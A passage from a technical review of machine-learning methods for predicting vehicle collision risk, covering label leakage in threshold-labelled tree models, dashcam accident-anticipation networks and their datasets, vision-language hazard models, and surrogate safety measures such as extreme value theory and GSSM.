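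### Why the trees scored so well

These results look like strong evidence for trees, but the labels did not record whether a collision followed. Patel created them with threshold rules on three of the eight features:

| Class | TTC | Minimum distance | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 s or more | 30 m or more | Up to 1 m/s² |
| 1 | 10 to 15 s | 20 to 30 m | 1 to 3 m/s² |
| 2 | 5 to 10 s | 10 to 20 m | 3 to 5 m/s² |
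| 3 | Below 5 s | Below 10 m | Above 5 m/s² |

The severity class is the worse of two classes, one for time to collision (TTC) and one for minimum distance. The controllability class is the worse of those for minimum distance and required deceleration.

A tree can reproduce the severity labels perfectly with six splits, each testing one feature against one threshold. If TTC is below 5 s or the minimum distance is below 10 m, the class is 3. If not, limits of 10 s and 20 m identify class 2, and limits of 15 s and 30 m separate class 1 from class 0. A neural network or a curved support vector boundary has to approximate the sharp corners of these rules with smooth functions. The ranking therefore shows which models copy threshold rules most easily. It gives no reason to expect trees to predict collisions better, and a car that can calculate the features could apply the six tests without learning.

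When Patel compared feature sets, the models given only time-based features predicted severity better than controllability. The label rules also help explain this result, because the time-based set includes TTC, one of the two features that define severity, but neither of the features that define controllability. Patel instead attributes the result to a direct link between time margins and the severity of an impact.

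The trees' 99.9% accuracy can't reveal a mistake in the labels either, because the trees would have learned any such mistake. Patel's formula for minimum distance gives the gap a car needs, so a larger value should mean more danger, yet the rules rate it as safer. With Patel's settings, two cars travelling at 25 m/s need about 107 m between them, which falls in class 0. At 5 m/s they need about 16 m, which falls in class 2. As printed, the rules would rate slow traffic as more severe than fast traffic, whatever the actual gap. Patel's discussion of the drives treats the minimum distance more like the gap the car kept, so the simulation may have used a different quantity.

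One validation result also looks wrong. After the car ahead left the lane, severity fell to class 0 but controllability went to class 3. The rules give this combination only when TTC is at least 15 s and the required deceleration is above 5 m/s². Two cars at steady speeds would have to be closing at more than 150 m/s to meet both conditions. A jump in the lead car's recorded acceleration, which Patel's formula for required deceleration includes, seems the likelier cause. Patel suggests instead that the ego vehicle may have had to readjust its driving.

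LADRI's procedure makes the accuracy figure even harder to interpret. If a model scores below 99%, the safety engineer may retrain it and also change the thresholds that define the labels. Accuracy can then rise because the labels have become easier to predict.

A better test would continue each drive in the simulator and record whether the cars collide within, say, three seconds. The models would then have to predict an outcome, and a threshold on TTC alone would serve as a baseline. The same labelling problem affects neural networks trained on images labelled with a distance formula.

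### Labels from recorded driving and real crashes

WorkZoneSafe's *Overview* describes a small project on recorded motorway traffic in which leakage, meaning that the inputs revealed the label, inflated the results. With time-headway features among its inputs, the near-miss classifier had a perfect area under the ROC curve of 1.0, where guessing scores 0.5. After the developer recognised the leakage and removed those features, boosted trees scored 0.864, a random forest 0.863 and logistic regression, a much simpler method, 0.813.

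Another remedy is to take the inputs from before the event. *A Short-Term Risk Prediction Method Based on In-Vehicle Perception Data* (Yao, Lyu and Liu, 2025) did this with data from 90 real drives on a 105 km route in Wuhan. The researchers identified risky events with thresholds on braking and the inverse of TTC, then checked them on video. To set the thresholds, they simulated the next few seconds 10,000 times for each moment, with random braking by the car ahead and random reaction times. The final set contained 942 risky samples (21%) and 3,533 normal ones. LightGBM, another form of gradient boosting, performed best, using 1.2 s of data ending 1.6 s before the event.

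The classifier predicts risk 1.6 s ahead, which is enough time for an automatic brake to act. However, the prediction partly relies on a present trend continuing, because a time to collision (TTC) that is already falling will often cross the threshold 1.6 s later. The share of risky samples is also far higher than in ordinary driving.

Tang and colleagues predicted further ahead, but for a stretch of road instead of a single vehicle. They filmed 12 motorway exits in southern China by drone for 212 hours and used each 30 s of traffic to predict whether a conflict would occur in the next 30 s. They defined a conflict as hard braking by a leading vehicle or a two-dimensional form of TTC below 4 s. Of their 18,325 samples, 8,978 (49%) were conflicts. XGBoost performed best. They chose the 4 s limit partly because it caught 97.3% of 37 near misses that people had reviewed, whereas a limit of 2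 or 3 s missed 15 to 30% of the dangerous interactions. This is some evidence that the label matches what people judge to be dangerous, although 37 cases is a small sample.

The choice of threshold can also affect which model looks best. *How Much Is Too Much?* (Kalantari, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) used 7,163 trips by 39 Belgian drivers and labelled risk by headway and harsh manoeuvres. XGBoost performed steadily as the thresholds changed. A neural network found more of the risky cases at low thresholds, but its results varied more between runs. No driver appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets (70%, 15% and 15% of the data), which prevents a model from scoring well just by recognising a driver's habits. Randomly splitting moments from the same drive would make the test much easier, since neighbouring samples are almost identical.

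Risk labels can come from human ratings instead of a formula. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) had people rate the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. The researchers used random forests and comparisons with real crashes, and concluded that near-crashes can substitute for crashes of moderate and high severity. They called for further work to make near-crashes a better substitute for extreme crashes.

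Scores are lower when the label is a real crash or its consequences. *Deep Forest with SHapley additive explanations on detailed risky driving behavior data* uses layers of forests to predict motorway crash risk and reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.825. The model correctly identified 75% of the positive cases and wrongly flagged 18.4% of the negative ones.

*RaX-Crash* (2025) used city crash records to predict how severe the injuries were once a crash had happened. An unweighted XGBoost model was right 79.0% of the time but identified none of the fatal cases. Giving rare classes more weight, as in the example of the split at 3 s, raised the share of fatal cases found to 7.7% and lowered accuracy to 78.3%. A weighted random forest found 3.8% of the fatal cases. These percentages would fit two and one out of 26 fatal cases, so the two models may differ by a single case. Weighting helps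 a model use the rare examples in its training data, but doesn't make up for having too few of them.

### Shapley values

Most of these studies use Shapley values to explain their models. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here it divides a prediction among the features. *Semantic4Safety* (2025), which applies it to types of road accident, gives the basic equation:

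prediction = baseline + contribution of feature 1 + contribution of feature 2 + …

The baseline is the model's average prediction. To find the contributions, the software reveals the features one at a time and records how much the prediction changes with each. The order matters, so it averages over all possible orders. Suppose the average risk is 0.20. It becomes 0.72 if the model knows only that the TTC is short, 0.30 if it knows only that it is raining, and 0.80 if it knows both:

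| Order | Change from short TTC | Change from rain |
|---|---|---|
| TTC first | 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.52 | 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08 |
| Rain first | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.51** | **0.09** |

The two contributions add up to 0.60, the difference between this prediction and the average. Eight features can be ordered in 40,320 ways, but a faster method for trees uses the structure of the splits to avoid going through every order.

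Patel calculated Shapley values for the boosted trees on the validation scenarios. Minimum distance and TTC had the most influence on severity, and minimum distance and required deceleration had the most on controllability. The rules had made the labels from these same features, so the Shapley values correctly showed that the model had learned the labelling rule. Patel takes the severity result as support for the idea that closeness in time and space determines how severe an incident is, but the result reflects how the rules defined severity. Engineers can use Shapley values to detect this kind of leakage. If one or two features have nearly all the influence, the label may have been calculated from them.

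A feature can also help predict risk without causing it. Hard braking, for example, is often a response to danger instead of its cause. Braking is among the most influential features in both the deep-forest study and the analysis by Yao and colleagues, who describe their analysis as causal. Patel is more cautious, saying it is unclear whether the LADRI model captures causes and recommending causal methods for future work.

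Kalantari and colleagues include whether the windscreen wipers are on as a feature, because it is a sign of rain or poor visibility. If wet roads lead to more risky events, having the wipers on could get a positive Shapley value, which would accurately explain the model's risk estimate. Switching the wipers off in the rain would then lower that estimate but make a crash more likely.

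## How do neural networks learn risk from labelled driving scenes?

The trees and support vector machines above need an engineer to choose their features. A neural network can instead learn its own features from raw camera images. It still depends on labels, so the question of where they come from remains.

### What the networks compute

A multilayer network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero.

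Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s, 20 m behind a car moving at 10 m/s, and a small network with invented weights estimates the risk. One unit computes max(0, ego speed − lead speed) = 5, and another computes max(0, 30 − gap) = 10. The output unit computes 0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 − 3 = 0, which the function 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts to a risk of 0.5. If the lead car speeds up to 15 m/s and the gap stays the same, the first unit drops to zero and the risk falls to 0.12.

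Training usually starts from random weights. The software compares the network's output with the label, calculates how the error would change with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over many thousands of examples.

This design suits short lists of features but not images. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, so a single layer of 1,000 units would need nearly 197 million weights. It would also have to learn what a car looks like separately for every position in the image. A convolutional network avoids both problems by sliding small filters across the image, using the same weights at every position. A filter of 5 by 5 pixels over three colour channels has only 75 weights plus a constant. Early filters often respond to edges, and later layers combine edges into larger shapes.

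A single image doesn't show whether the gap is shrinking. For sequences, a recurrent network reads one time step after another and carries a memory forward. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network that controls its memory with "gates", which are numbers between 0 and 1 that it calculates from the current input and its own previous output:

- new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content
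- output = output gate × tanh(new memory), where tanh squeezes the value to between −1 and 1

If the memory holds 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the new content is −0.4, the new memory is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.52. With a forget gate close to 1, the network can retain the information that a pedestrian has disappeared behind a van for many steps. An ordinary LSTM suits sequences of measurements such as speeds, while a convolutional LSTM can process video because it uses sliding filters inside its gates.

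Most of the strongest recent video models are transformers, which compare all parts of a short clip with each other and weight each part by its relevance.

### Risk from a video game

In *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Vehicles of Higher Automation Levels by Deep Learning* (2018), Feth, Akram and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, the institute behind SINADRA, and the German AI research centre DFKI made an early attempt to estimate risk directly from images. They collected scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V because real driving could not easily supply enough. They mounted two virtual cameras 16 cm apart on a car, and software used the shift between the two images to calculate a disparity map, which shows how close each object is. Removing badly matched pairs left 106,170 usable scenes. Their network, with five convolutional layers followed by five ordinary ones, took the left image and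 the disparity map as input and output a single number.

The label came from a formula, as in LADRI. It was the inverse of the time headway to the nearest vehicle in front, capped and scaled between 0 and 1, so that a headway of 0.24 s gives 0.21. The formula treats the other vehicle as stationary and ignores which way either vehicle is heading. Feth and colleagues knew it overstates risk, but chose it because better measures rarely indicate danger and would have required far more images.

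The mean squared error on the test scenes was 0.0147, so a typical error (its square root) was 0.12. The researchers counted a headway below 1.5 s as critical, and a headway of 1.5 s corresponds to a label of 0.033. The typical error is more than three times this threshold.

In one scene labelled 0.75, the network gave 0.39. The ego vehicle was passing a car that had just left the camera's view, but the formula still counted that car as the nearest. More training could not have corrected this error because the car was not in the image. Feth and colleagues regard the mismatch between the camera's view and the area used for the label as a major reason for the poor results.

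The network classified 72.87% of the scenes correctly. Always answering "critical" would have been almost as accurate, because 72.33% of the scenes were critical. The network recognised 87% of the critical scenes but also rated 65% of the uncritical ones as critical.

Even these figures may overstate the network's performance. The researchers split the recorded frames at random, with 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, so a test frame may have a near-copy in the training data. The classification figures also cover all 106,170 scenes, including those used for training. However, the validation error began to rise about halfway through training, which would be surprising if most validation frames had near-copies that the network could memorise. Near-copies probably improved the results somewhat, and assigning each drive to a single group would have removed the doubt. Feth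 and colleagues considered the network far from usable in a safety-critical role, and proposed such networks only as an addition to more conservative systems.

### A distribution instead of a single number

*Deep Predictive Models for Collision Risk Assessment in Autonomous Driving* (Strickland, Fainekos and Ben Amor, 2017) uses simulated collisions as labels. Its Bayesian convolutional LSTM predicts whether two cars approaching an intersection will collide. The model takes five consecutive frames, recorded at 20 frames a second, from up to three cameras on the ego vehicle, and can also take that vehicle's speed, position and driving commands.

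Strickland and colleagues estimated the network's uncertainty using dropout, which switches off a random selection of connections. Engineers normally use dropout only during training, to stop a network from memorising its examples. Strickland and colleagues kept it on afterwards and ran the same input through the network up to 1,000 times, with different connections switched off each time. The outputs form a histogram that approximates a probability distribution.

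The shape of the histogram shows whether the runs disagree, which an average would hide. If half the runs give 0.1 and half give 0.9, the mean is 0.5, the same as if every run had given 0.5. The researchers saw two peaks like this when a car approached head-on in the other lane, and the peaks merged into one as it went past. Even when the runs agree, they can all be wrong if the situation is unlike any in the network's training data.

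The network was right 82.2% of the time with all inputs and 82.0% with camera images alone, so the vehicle's own speed and commands added almost nothing. Adding two mirror cameras to the dashcam raised accuracy from 70.9% to 82.0%.

The near-duplicate problem is clearer here than in the video-game study, because the test sequences came from the same simulated encounters as the training sequences, and neighbouring sequences overlapped. The researchers report that the image-only network was more than 68% accurate on data that did not resemble the training scenes. Even that figure is weak evidence of how well the network would do on real streets, because the simulation contained only two cars, four kinds of encounter and little scenery.

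### Labels from real crashes

Dashcam footage has since made it possible to train networks on real accidents. In accident anticipation, a network processes a video and outputs a risk score at every moment before a possible crash. Annotators can easily mark the time of impact, but not how dangerous the scene was beforehand.

Older methods labelled every frame of an accident video 1 and every frame of a safe video 0, usually with less weight on frames long before the crash. A calm stretch of road several seconds before an accident therefore counted as dangerous. *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single score for each frame with separate scores for a crash 0.1 s ahead, 0.2 s ahead and so on up to 2 s. Only the score for the true crash time is labelled 1.

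*Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (Hicsonmez, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) presents PRE-ACT, a network that learns from a label that stays at 0 until two seconds before the crash and then rises towards 1. With the paper's settings, the label reaches 0.82 one second before impact. The network is also trained to score later moments as riskier than earlier ones. The rising label gives it more to learn from than a yes-or-no label, but the researchers chose the shape of the rise rather than deriving it from measured risk.

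### How early is a warning?

Researchers usually report average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) and the mean time from the first alarm to the accident. This time is easy to inflate because researchers often average it over all alarm thresholds, including very low ones, and because an alarm raised for no good reason counts as an early warning if a crash follows.

Caselli, Trinci and colleagues (2026), in *FLaRA*, retested two older networks on clips from the dashcam company Nexar. In clips with a crash or near-crash, the event came 10.9 s after the start on average. Both networks gave warnings more than 10 s before the event on average, but their areas under the ROC curve were 0.46 and 0.41, slightly worse than guessing (0.5). The long lead times therefore reflect early alarms in both safe and dangerous clips.

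People react much later. *BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025) asked ten people certified in defensive driving to mark when they would take action in 726 crash and near-crash videos. The median time was 1.7 s before impact, and 90% of the times were between 0.7 and 3.5 s.

Zhao and colleagues therefore count an alarm only if it comes after the first visible sign of the accident, give missed accidents a lead time of zero, and consider only thresholds with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. They measure this rate on half-second clips, so the limit still allows up to 12 false alarms a minute, although they regard more than one a minute as unacceptable.

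### Too few safe clips

Researchers can measure false alarms only on footage of safe driving, and the older datasets contain little suitable footage. Two popular ones, DADA-2000 and DoTA, contain only accident videos, so researchers cut "safe" clips from the minutes or seconds before each accident. A third, A3D, has 1,087 accident clips and 114 normal ones, according to *Predict and Resist* (2025).

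The Car Crash Dataset (CCD) has enough normal clips, but they come from a different source from its accident clips. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan (2026) explain in *VAGNet* that the accident videos are mostly poor-quality YouTube clips, while the normal videos are sharp recordings from a research collection. A network can tell the two apart by picture quality, which probably explains the average precision above 99% in many earlier studies. *VAGNet* and *STAGNet* (2025) both leave out CCD for this reason, but *NSF-HRPT* (2026) still treats it as a standard benchmark.

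Many of the accidents also don't involve the car with the camera. Goldshmidt and colleagues reviewed the test videos and found this was true of 40% of the accidents in DADA-2000, 44% in DoTA and 92% in DAD, another common collection. A network trained on these collections learns to raise an alarm even for a crash between other cars two lanes away.

Removing these accidents leaves very unbalanced test sets. DoTA keeps 327 crashes and 40 safe clips, so random guessing scores an average precision of 89%. One of the older networks tested by Caselli and colleagues also scored 89%. DAD keeps 13 crashes and 301 safe clips, so guessing scores only 4%, and missing a single crash can noticeably change the result. Nexar's own test set is balanced, with 672 clips of crashes or near-crashes and 672 safe clips, and all of its crashes and near-crashes involve the ego vehicle.

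### Results from 2025 and 2026

The best recent systems start from large video models that have learned how scenes change from general video. BADAS, Nexar's system, fine-tunes such a model on dashcam clips. FLaRA predicts the network's internal representation of the next two seconds, then classifies that prediction. Its advantage over BADAS in area under the ROC curve grew from 1.3 percentage points at 0.5 seconds before the event to 5.4 points at 1.5 seconds, when a forecast should help most.

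*Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version of BADAS. Nexar ran the first version over millions of recorded drives to find clips that looked risky, and people then checked those clips. This helped increase the training set from 40,000 videos to 178,500.

| System | Test data | Accuracy measure | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAGNet | DAD | Average precision 78.0% | 4.41 s |
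| VAGNet | Nexar, 5 s clips | Average precision 81.3% | 4.69 s |
| FLaRA | Nexar | Average precision 86.6% | 3.74 s |
| BADAS-2.0 | Nexar challenge | Average precision 94.0% | 1.31 s (on a separate set of rare situations) |
| PRE-ACT | CAP | Average recall 48% with at most 10% false alarms | 1.13 s |
| PRE-ACT | DADA | Average recall 44% with at most 10% false alarms | 1.07 s |

The lead times at the top of the table do not show better warnings. DAD clips last 5 s and the crash falls in the last half-second, so VAGNet's 4.41 s means that its alarm comes, on average, almost as soon as the clip begins. FLaRA's 3.74 s is also longer than the 1.9 s by which people recognised the danger on average. Caselli and colleagues interpret this as detecting danger before a human could see the signs. The stricter scoring would count such alarms as false, which seems the safer reading because the lead times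 are averaged over thresholds.

PRE-ACT's results give a more realistic idea of how early a network can predict a crash from video. On CAP, a large collection of accident videos, its average recall was 78% at half a second before the crash, 47% at one second and 20% at 1.5 seconds. The network by Zhao and colleagues did slightly better at 1.5 seconds, with 21%. Half a second's warning is useful to an automatic emergency braking system but too short for most drivers to react.

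A longer average lead time can be a sign of a weaker model. The smallest version of BADAS-2.0 warns 1.46 s ahead on average, compared with 1.31 s for the largest, but it catches 85.5% of events in time, compared with 91.3% for the largest. Goldshmidt and colleagues explain that the smallest version misses the crashes that develop late, whose short warnings would have lowered its average. Animals on the road remain the hardest case, and the largest version catches 78.9% of those events in time.

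BADAS-2.0 also cut the false-alarm rate on the Nexar challenge from 10.9% to 4.6%. Each decision covers a two-second window of video, so if ordinary driving resembled the safe test clips, the model would wrongly flag about 1.4 windows a minute, which is still above the limit that Zhao and colleagues suggest. Speed is no longer an obstacle, since the largest version takes 41 ms per decision on a computer designed for vehicles and robots, and the smallest takes 6 ms.

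### What language models add

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text, so it can name a hazard as well as score it. *DriveSafe* (2026) describes one that outputs a caption, a suggested action and a judgement of whether there is a risk. When a car ahead was waiting at a red light, the suggested action was to stop.

Such explanations are not yet dependable. Nexar trained a 4-billion-parameter model to describe the hazard BADAS-2.0 found and recommend an action. Its recommendation matched the human label in 43.6% of cases, up from 12.2% before training. The test required identical wording, so the share of sensible recommendations is probably higher.

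Specialised video networks have predicted crashes better than language models in most direct comparisons. Cosmos-Reason2, a vision-language model from Nvidia, scored an average precision of 74% on the Nexar challenge and 86% after training on BADAS data, compared with 94% for BADAS-2.0. On the 13 crashes in DAD, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23% before such training and 66% after it, while BADAS-2.0 scored 92%. Nexar was testing its own product, BADAS-2.0, in these comparisons, and newer general models may do better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from 2025.

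*Observe Before You Alert* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) presents VLAlert, a vision-language system that has beaten the public version of BADAS. Once a second, VLAlert selects one of three actions: stay silent, observe or alert. Observing postpones the warning and changes which frames the model processes next. The model generates a few words of evidence for each frame, and small additional networks use its internal signals during this step to select the action.

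On 1,219 dashcam videos, VLAlert had an area under the ROC curve of 0.689, compared with 0.610 for the public BADAS. Only 18.8% of VLAlert's one-second alerts were correct, compared with 18.4% for BADAS. In another test, on 221 clips in which a driver took over from an assistance system, VLAlert gave an alert during the last five seconds before the takeover in 88.7% of clips, BADAS in 74.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without special training, in 3.2%. Every clip contained a takeover, so a model that alerts more readily has an advantage on this measure.

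*Collision risk prediction and takeover requirements assessment* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports 88% accuracy for a language model that uses radar and video data. As the video-game study showed, an accuracy figure means little unless we also know what share of the cases were dangerous.

Delay depends mostly on the size of the model, where it runs and how much it writes:

- DriveSafe's language model takes 7 to 11 ms per token (a word or part of a word), so a caption of 30 tokens takes 0.2 to 0.3 s.
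- A large model queried over the internet took a median of 2.9 s per risk decision in *LSRE* (2025). A car at 15 m/s travels 44 m in that time, and driving software normally updates 10 to 20 times a second.

The most capable general models can take longer still. In *DrivingBench* (2026), they drove a real Toyota Corolla by sending it motion commands. The median time from a model's previous action to its next motion command was 4.9 s for the fastest model, Astra, and 22.2 s for the slowest, Fable. These times are for driving decisions, including however much reasoning the models did, so a plain risk rating could be quicker.

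Developers can avoid much of the delay by having the model output a collision score instead of text. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) keeps a pretrained vision-language network unchanged and adds small trainable layers that produce the score. The score comes without a written explanation.

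## Can risk be learned without crash labels?

Networks that anticipate accidents need recordings of crashes, which are scarce even in very large studies. The American SHRP2 study recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,500 volunteers in six states over three years. In *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?*, the US Transportation Research Board lists 1,541 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes in about 35 million miles, or one crash every 23,000 miles. To find these events, researchers ran a dozen search algorithms over 5.5 million trip files and checked the results by hand, according to the *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*.

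Near-crashes add more examples, but they have no impact to measure. McClafferty and Walker (2024) point out in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* that near-crashes are hard to define and that their severity is hard to rate.

Data from ordinary driving is much easier to collect than crash data, and it shows how much room drivers usually leave each other. A model can learn these usual distances and then treat an encounter as risky if the road users are unusually close for the circumstances.

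### Extending near misses to collisions

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. In traffic safety, researchers fit a curve to the closest near misses and extend it to the point of collision.

Suppose the shortest time to collision (TTC) at a junction is around 2 s in a typical hour, and these hourly minimums vary on a scale of 0.4 s (invented numbers). A collision means a TTC of zero, which is *z* = 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 scale units away. The generalised extreme value distribution then gives:

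p(collision within an hour) = 1 − exp(−(1 + ξ*z*)^(−1/ξ))

The shape parameter ξ determines how quickly the tail of the curve thins out. (At ξ = 0, the inner term becomes e^(−*z*).) Small changes in ξ have a large effect:

| Shape ξ | Probability of a collision within an hour |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7% |
| 0 | 0.7% |
| −0.1 | 0.1% |
| −0.2 | 0 |

The four curves differ little near 2 s, where most of the data lie, so it may not be possible to tell from the data which one is right. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) makes this objection and calls the assumptions about the tail strong and hard to verify. According to the paper, near-miss measures are reliable for ranking situations by severity but not for estimating absolute risk.

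Researchers have nevertheless applied the method to live traffic. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how Anis and colleagues calculated two-dimensional TTC from automated vehicles' sensor data and used extreme value models to estimate crash risk in real time on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

### How GSSM scores a gap

*Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) presents the generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM), which applies similar reasoning to ordinary encounters instead of near misses. Its derivation comes from *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2024).

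A neural network takes as input the context of an encounter between two vehicles. In the basic version, this includes their sizes and speeds, the difference in their velocities, the other vehicle's heading and the direction in which it lies. Without being given the actual spacing between the vehicles, the network predicts a lognormal distribution of the spacings that are normal in that context. The logarithm of the spacing follows a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so the median spacing is e^μ. Jiao and colleagues chose this distribution because many studies had found that it fits the gaps between road users best.

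Training needs no risk labels because the network predicts spacing, and every recorded moment includes the actual spacing. The software adjusts the network to make the recorded spacings as probable as possible.

To score a new encounter with spacing *s*, the software takes four steps:

1. It calculates *F*, the share of ordinary encounters in this context that are closer than *s*. This is Φ((ln *s* − μ) ÷ σ), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard Gaussian below *x*.
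2. The probability that none of *n* ordinary encounters is closer than *s* is (1 − *F*)ⁿ.
3. It finds the *n* for which this probability is one half: *n* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − *F*).
4. The score is the base-10 logarithm of *n*.

In other words, *n* is the number of ordinary encounters that gives an even chance of seeing at least one closer than *s*. If the median spacing is 20 m and σ is 0.5, the results are:

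| Spacing | Share of encounters that are closer | *n* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 8 m | 3.3% | 20 | 1.3 |
| 5 m | 0.28% | 249 | 2.4 |

The same 8 m gap would score 0 in a slow queue where the median gap is 8 m. A fixed distance threshold would treat the two cases alike.

GSSM doesn't extend the curve to a collision, but its high scores still depend on the curve's tail. If σ were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the score for 5 m would rise from 2.4 to 3.4, and *n* from about 250 to 2,600. The 2024 version used a Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting flexible curves, instead of a neural network. Jiao and colleagues warn that their approximation of the Gaussian process may underestimate the variance, which would make close encounters look rarer than they are.

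### Is the score a collision probability?

The 2024 paper calls (1 − *F*)ⁿ the "conflict probability", which is easy to misread. For the 8 m gap above, it is 97% if *n* is 1, 50% if *n* is 20 and 3% if *n* is 100. Only *n*, the chosen level of extremeness, differs between these cases. Jiao and colleagues state that conflict probability is not collision probability. In their theory, collision probability corresponds to *n* approaching infinity, a case they leave aside.

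A rough comparison shows how much a score can differ from the probability of a collision. About one in 360 ordinary encounters is closer than the one that scores 2.4. SHRP2 recorded one crash in about 3,500 trips, and a single trip can include many encounters, so nearly all encounters this close must end safely. Calibrating the scores to give collision probabilities would mean counting how often crashes follow each score, which requires the crash data that the method was designed to do without.

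The score also leaves out severity and the time at which a collision would occur.

### Tests on near-crashes and crashes

Jiao and colleagues trained the 2024 version on lane-changing traffic that drones had filmed over German motorways. They tested it on near-crashes from the 100-Car study, which recorded American drivers in the early 2000s. The study's cars had radars and accelerometers but no overhead view, so the researchers had to reconstruct the vehicles' positions. Of the 828 events, they could reconstruct 180, and only 11 of those were crashes. They selected 66 near-crashes that began calmly and treated the first 3 s of each as safe and the last 3 s before the closest approach as dangerous.

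| Measure and alarm threshold | Alarm in the dangerous period | Alarm in the safe period |
|---|---|---|
| Learned measure, *n* = 17 | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| TTC, 4.2 s | 93.9% | 0% |
| Required deceleration, 0.45 m/s² | 92.4% | 7.6% |

The researchers chose each threshold using the same events they tested it on, so all three results are probably somewhat optimistic. The learned measure did about as well as TTC, but TTC typically warned earlier. The test favoured TTC because 64 of the 66 events involved the car ahead or behind. Still, a model of German motorway traffic worked on American near-crashes from more than a decade earlier, which is encouraging.

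The two measures disagreed much more about lane changes. Among 13,364 lane changes in the German recordings, both flagged the same 67 conflicts, TTC alone flagged 18 and the learned measure alone flagged 665. Jiao and colleagues see the 665 as evidence that their measure covers sideways conflicts that TTC misses. Some could equally be false alarms, since nobody independently judged which lane changes were dangerous. A threshold of *n* = 17 also implies that about 4% of ordinary moments will trigger an alarm if the model describes traffic correctly.

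In 2026, Jiao and colleagues tested GSSM models on a much larger scale, using 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes. *Data underlying the publication Learning collision risk proactively* lists training samples from the German motorways, from Argoverse, a collection of urban driving data, and from SHRP2. A basic GSSM, which uses only the vehicles' motion at the present instant, reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.9, with a median warning time of 2.6 s. It warned earlier and more accurately than existing measures in rear-end, merging and turning encounters.

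People take 1 to 1.3 s to brake for an obstacle, so a warning 2.6 s ahead would leave a driver who is slow to react about 1.3 s of braking. Braking at 6 m/s² for that long would slow the car by 28 km/h. The area of 0.9 would probably be lower in everyday driving, where dangerous moments are much rarer.

Adding information about the interaction and its surroundings improved the results further. In the thesis *Proactive Collision Risk Quantification in Multi-directional Traffic Interactions*, Jiao (2026) reports that rain, lighting and the road surface all significantly affected risk. More training data and more contextual factors also helped the model infer extreme conflicts from everyday driving.

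Most of the 2,591 events are near-crashes, but Li and colleagues also ran a separate test using only crashes from SHRP2. With the alarm threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of these crashes, 93.7% of GSSM's alarms were justified, compared with 75.6% for the best of three motion-based formulas. This is good evidence that learning from ordinary traffic can help recognise real crashes.

### Are crashes an extreme form of ordinary driving?

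GSSM assumes that ordinary encounters, near-crashes and crashes lie on a single scale. Researchers have disputed this for years. *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) describes one group who think a conflict becomes a crash when nobody takes evasive action, and another who regard conflicts and crashes as mutually exclusive. It also argues that the usual safety measures don't explain what turns a near-crash into a crash.

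Cheng and colleagues analysed a crash at an intersection in Hunan and the harmless merging encounter described earlier. In the crash, evasive acceleration (the smallest relative acceleration that would have prevented contact) was 1.25 m/s² at 1.7 s before impact. In the merging encounter, it peaked at almost the same value, 1.21 m/s². The outcomes differed because one of the merging drivers then slowed down in time, while nobody in Hunan did enough to prevent the crash. No measure of the situation at that moment could have fully predicted what the drivers would do next.

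Cheng and colleagues also calculated how much of the uncertainty about the outcome each measure removed. Evasive acceleration removed 11% three seconds before impact, more than any other measure they tested, and 92% half a second before impact. They did not test GSSM, whose fuller versions use more information, but any model that relies on present motion has similar difficulty predicting the outcome seconds ahead.

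The scale can fail when a driver is distracted. Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s with the median gap of 20 m between them, and the rear driver is looking at a phone. The score is 0. The front car then brakes at 6 m/s², and the gap shrinks to 8 m after 2 s and to zero after 2.6 s. If the normal spacing stayed at 20 m, the score would reach 1.3 only 0.6 s before impact. GSSM should do better because a higher closing speed changes the context and probably raises the network's estimate of normal spacing. But before the front car brakes, the gap doesn't show that the rear driver is distracted.

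Braking by the ego vehicle can also hide a conflict. In one of the three near-crashes that the 2024 version missed, a car merged in front of the ego vehicle, which had to brake. The model's context included the ego vehicle's acceleration, and the estimated conflict probability stayed below 0.5 throughout. Jiao and colleagues explain that the model treated the braking as successful prevention. That may be reasonable for a driver who has already reacted, but if the braking is too weak, the score could understate the remaining danger.

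A measure based on the spacing between two vehicles also can't warn of a car that leaves the road on its own.

### Does less space always mean more risk?

The other assumption is that, within a given context, risk rises as spacing shrinks. Jiao and colleagues support this with studies in which people became less comfortable as other vehicles came closer.

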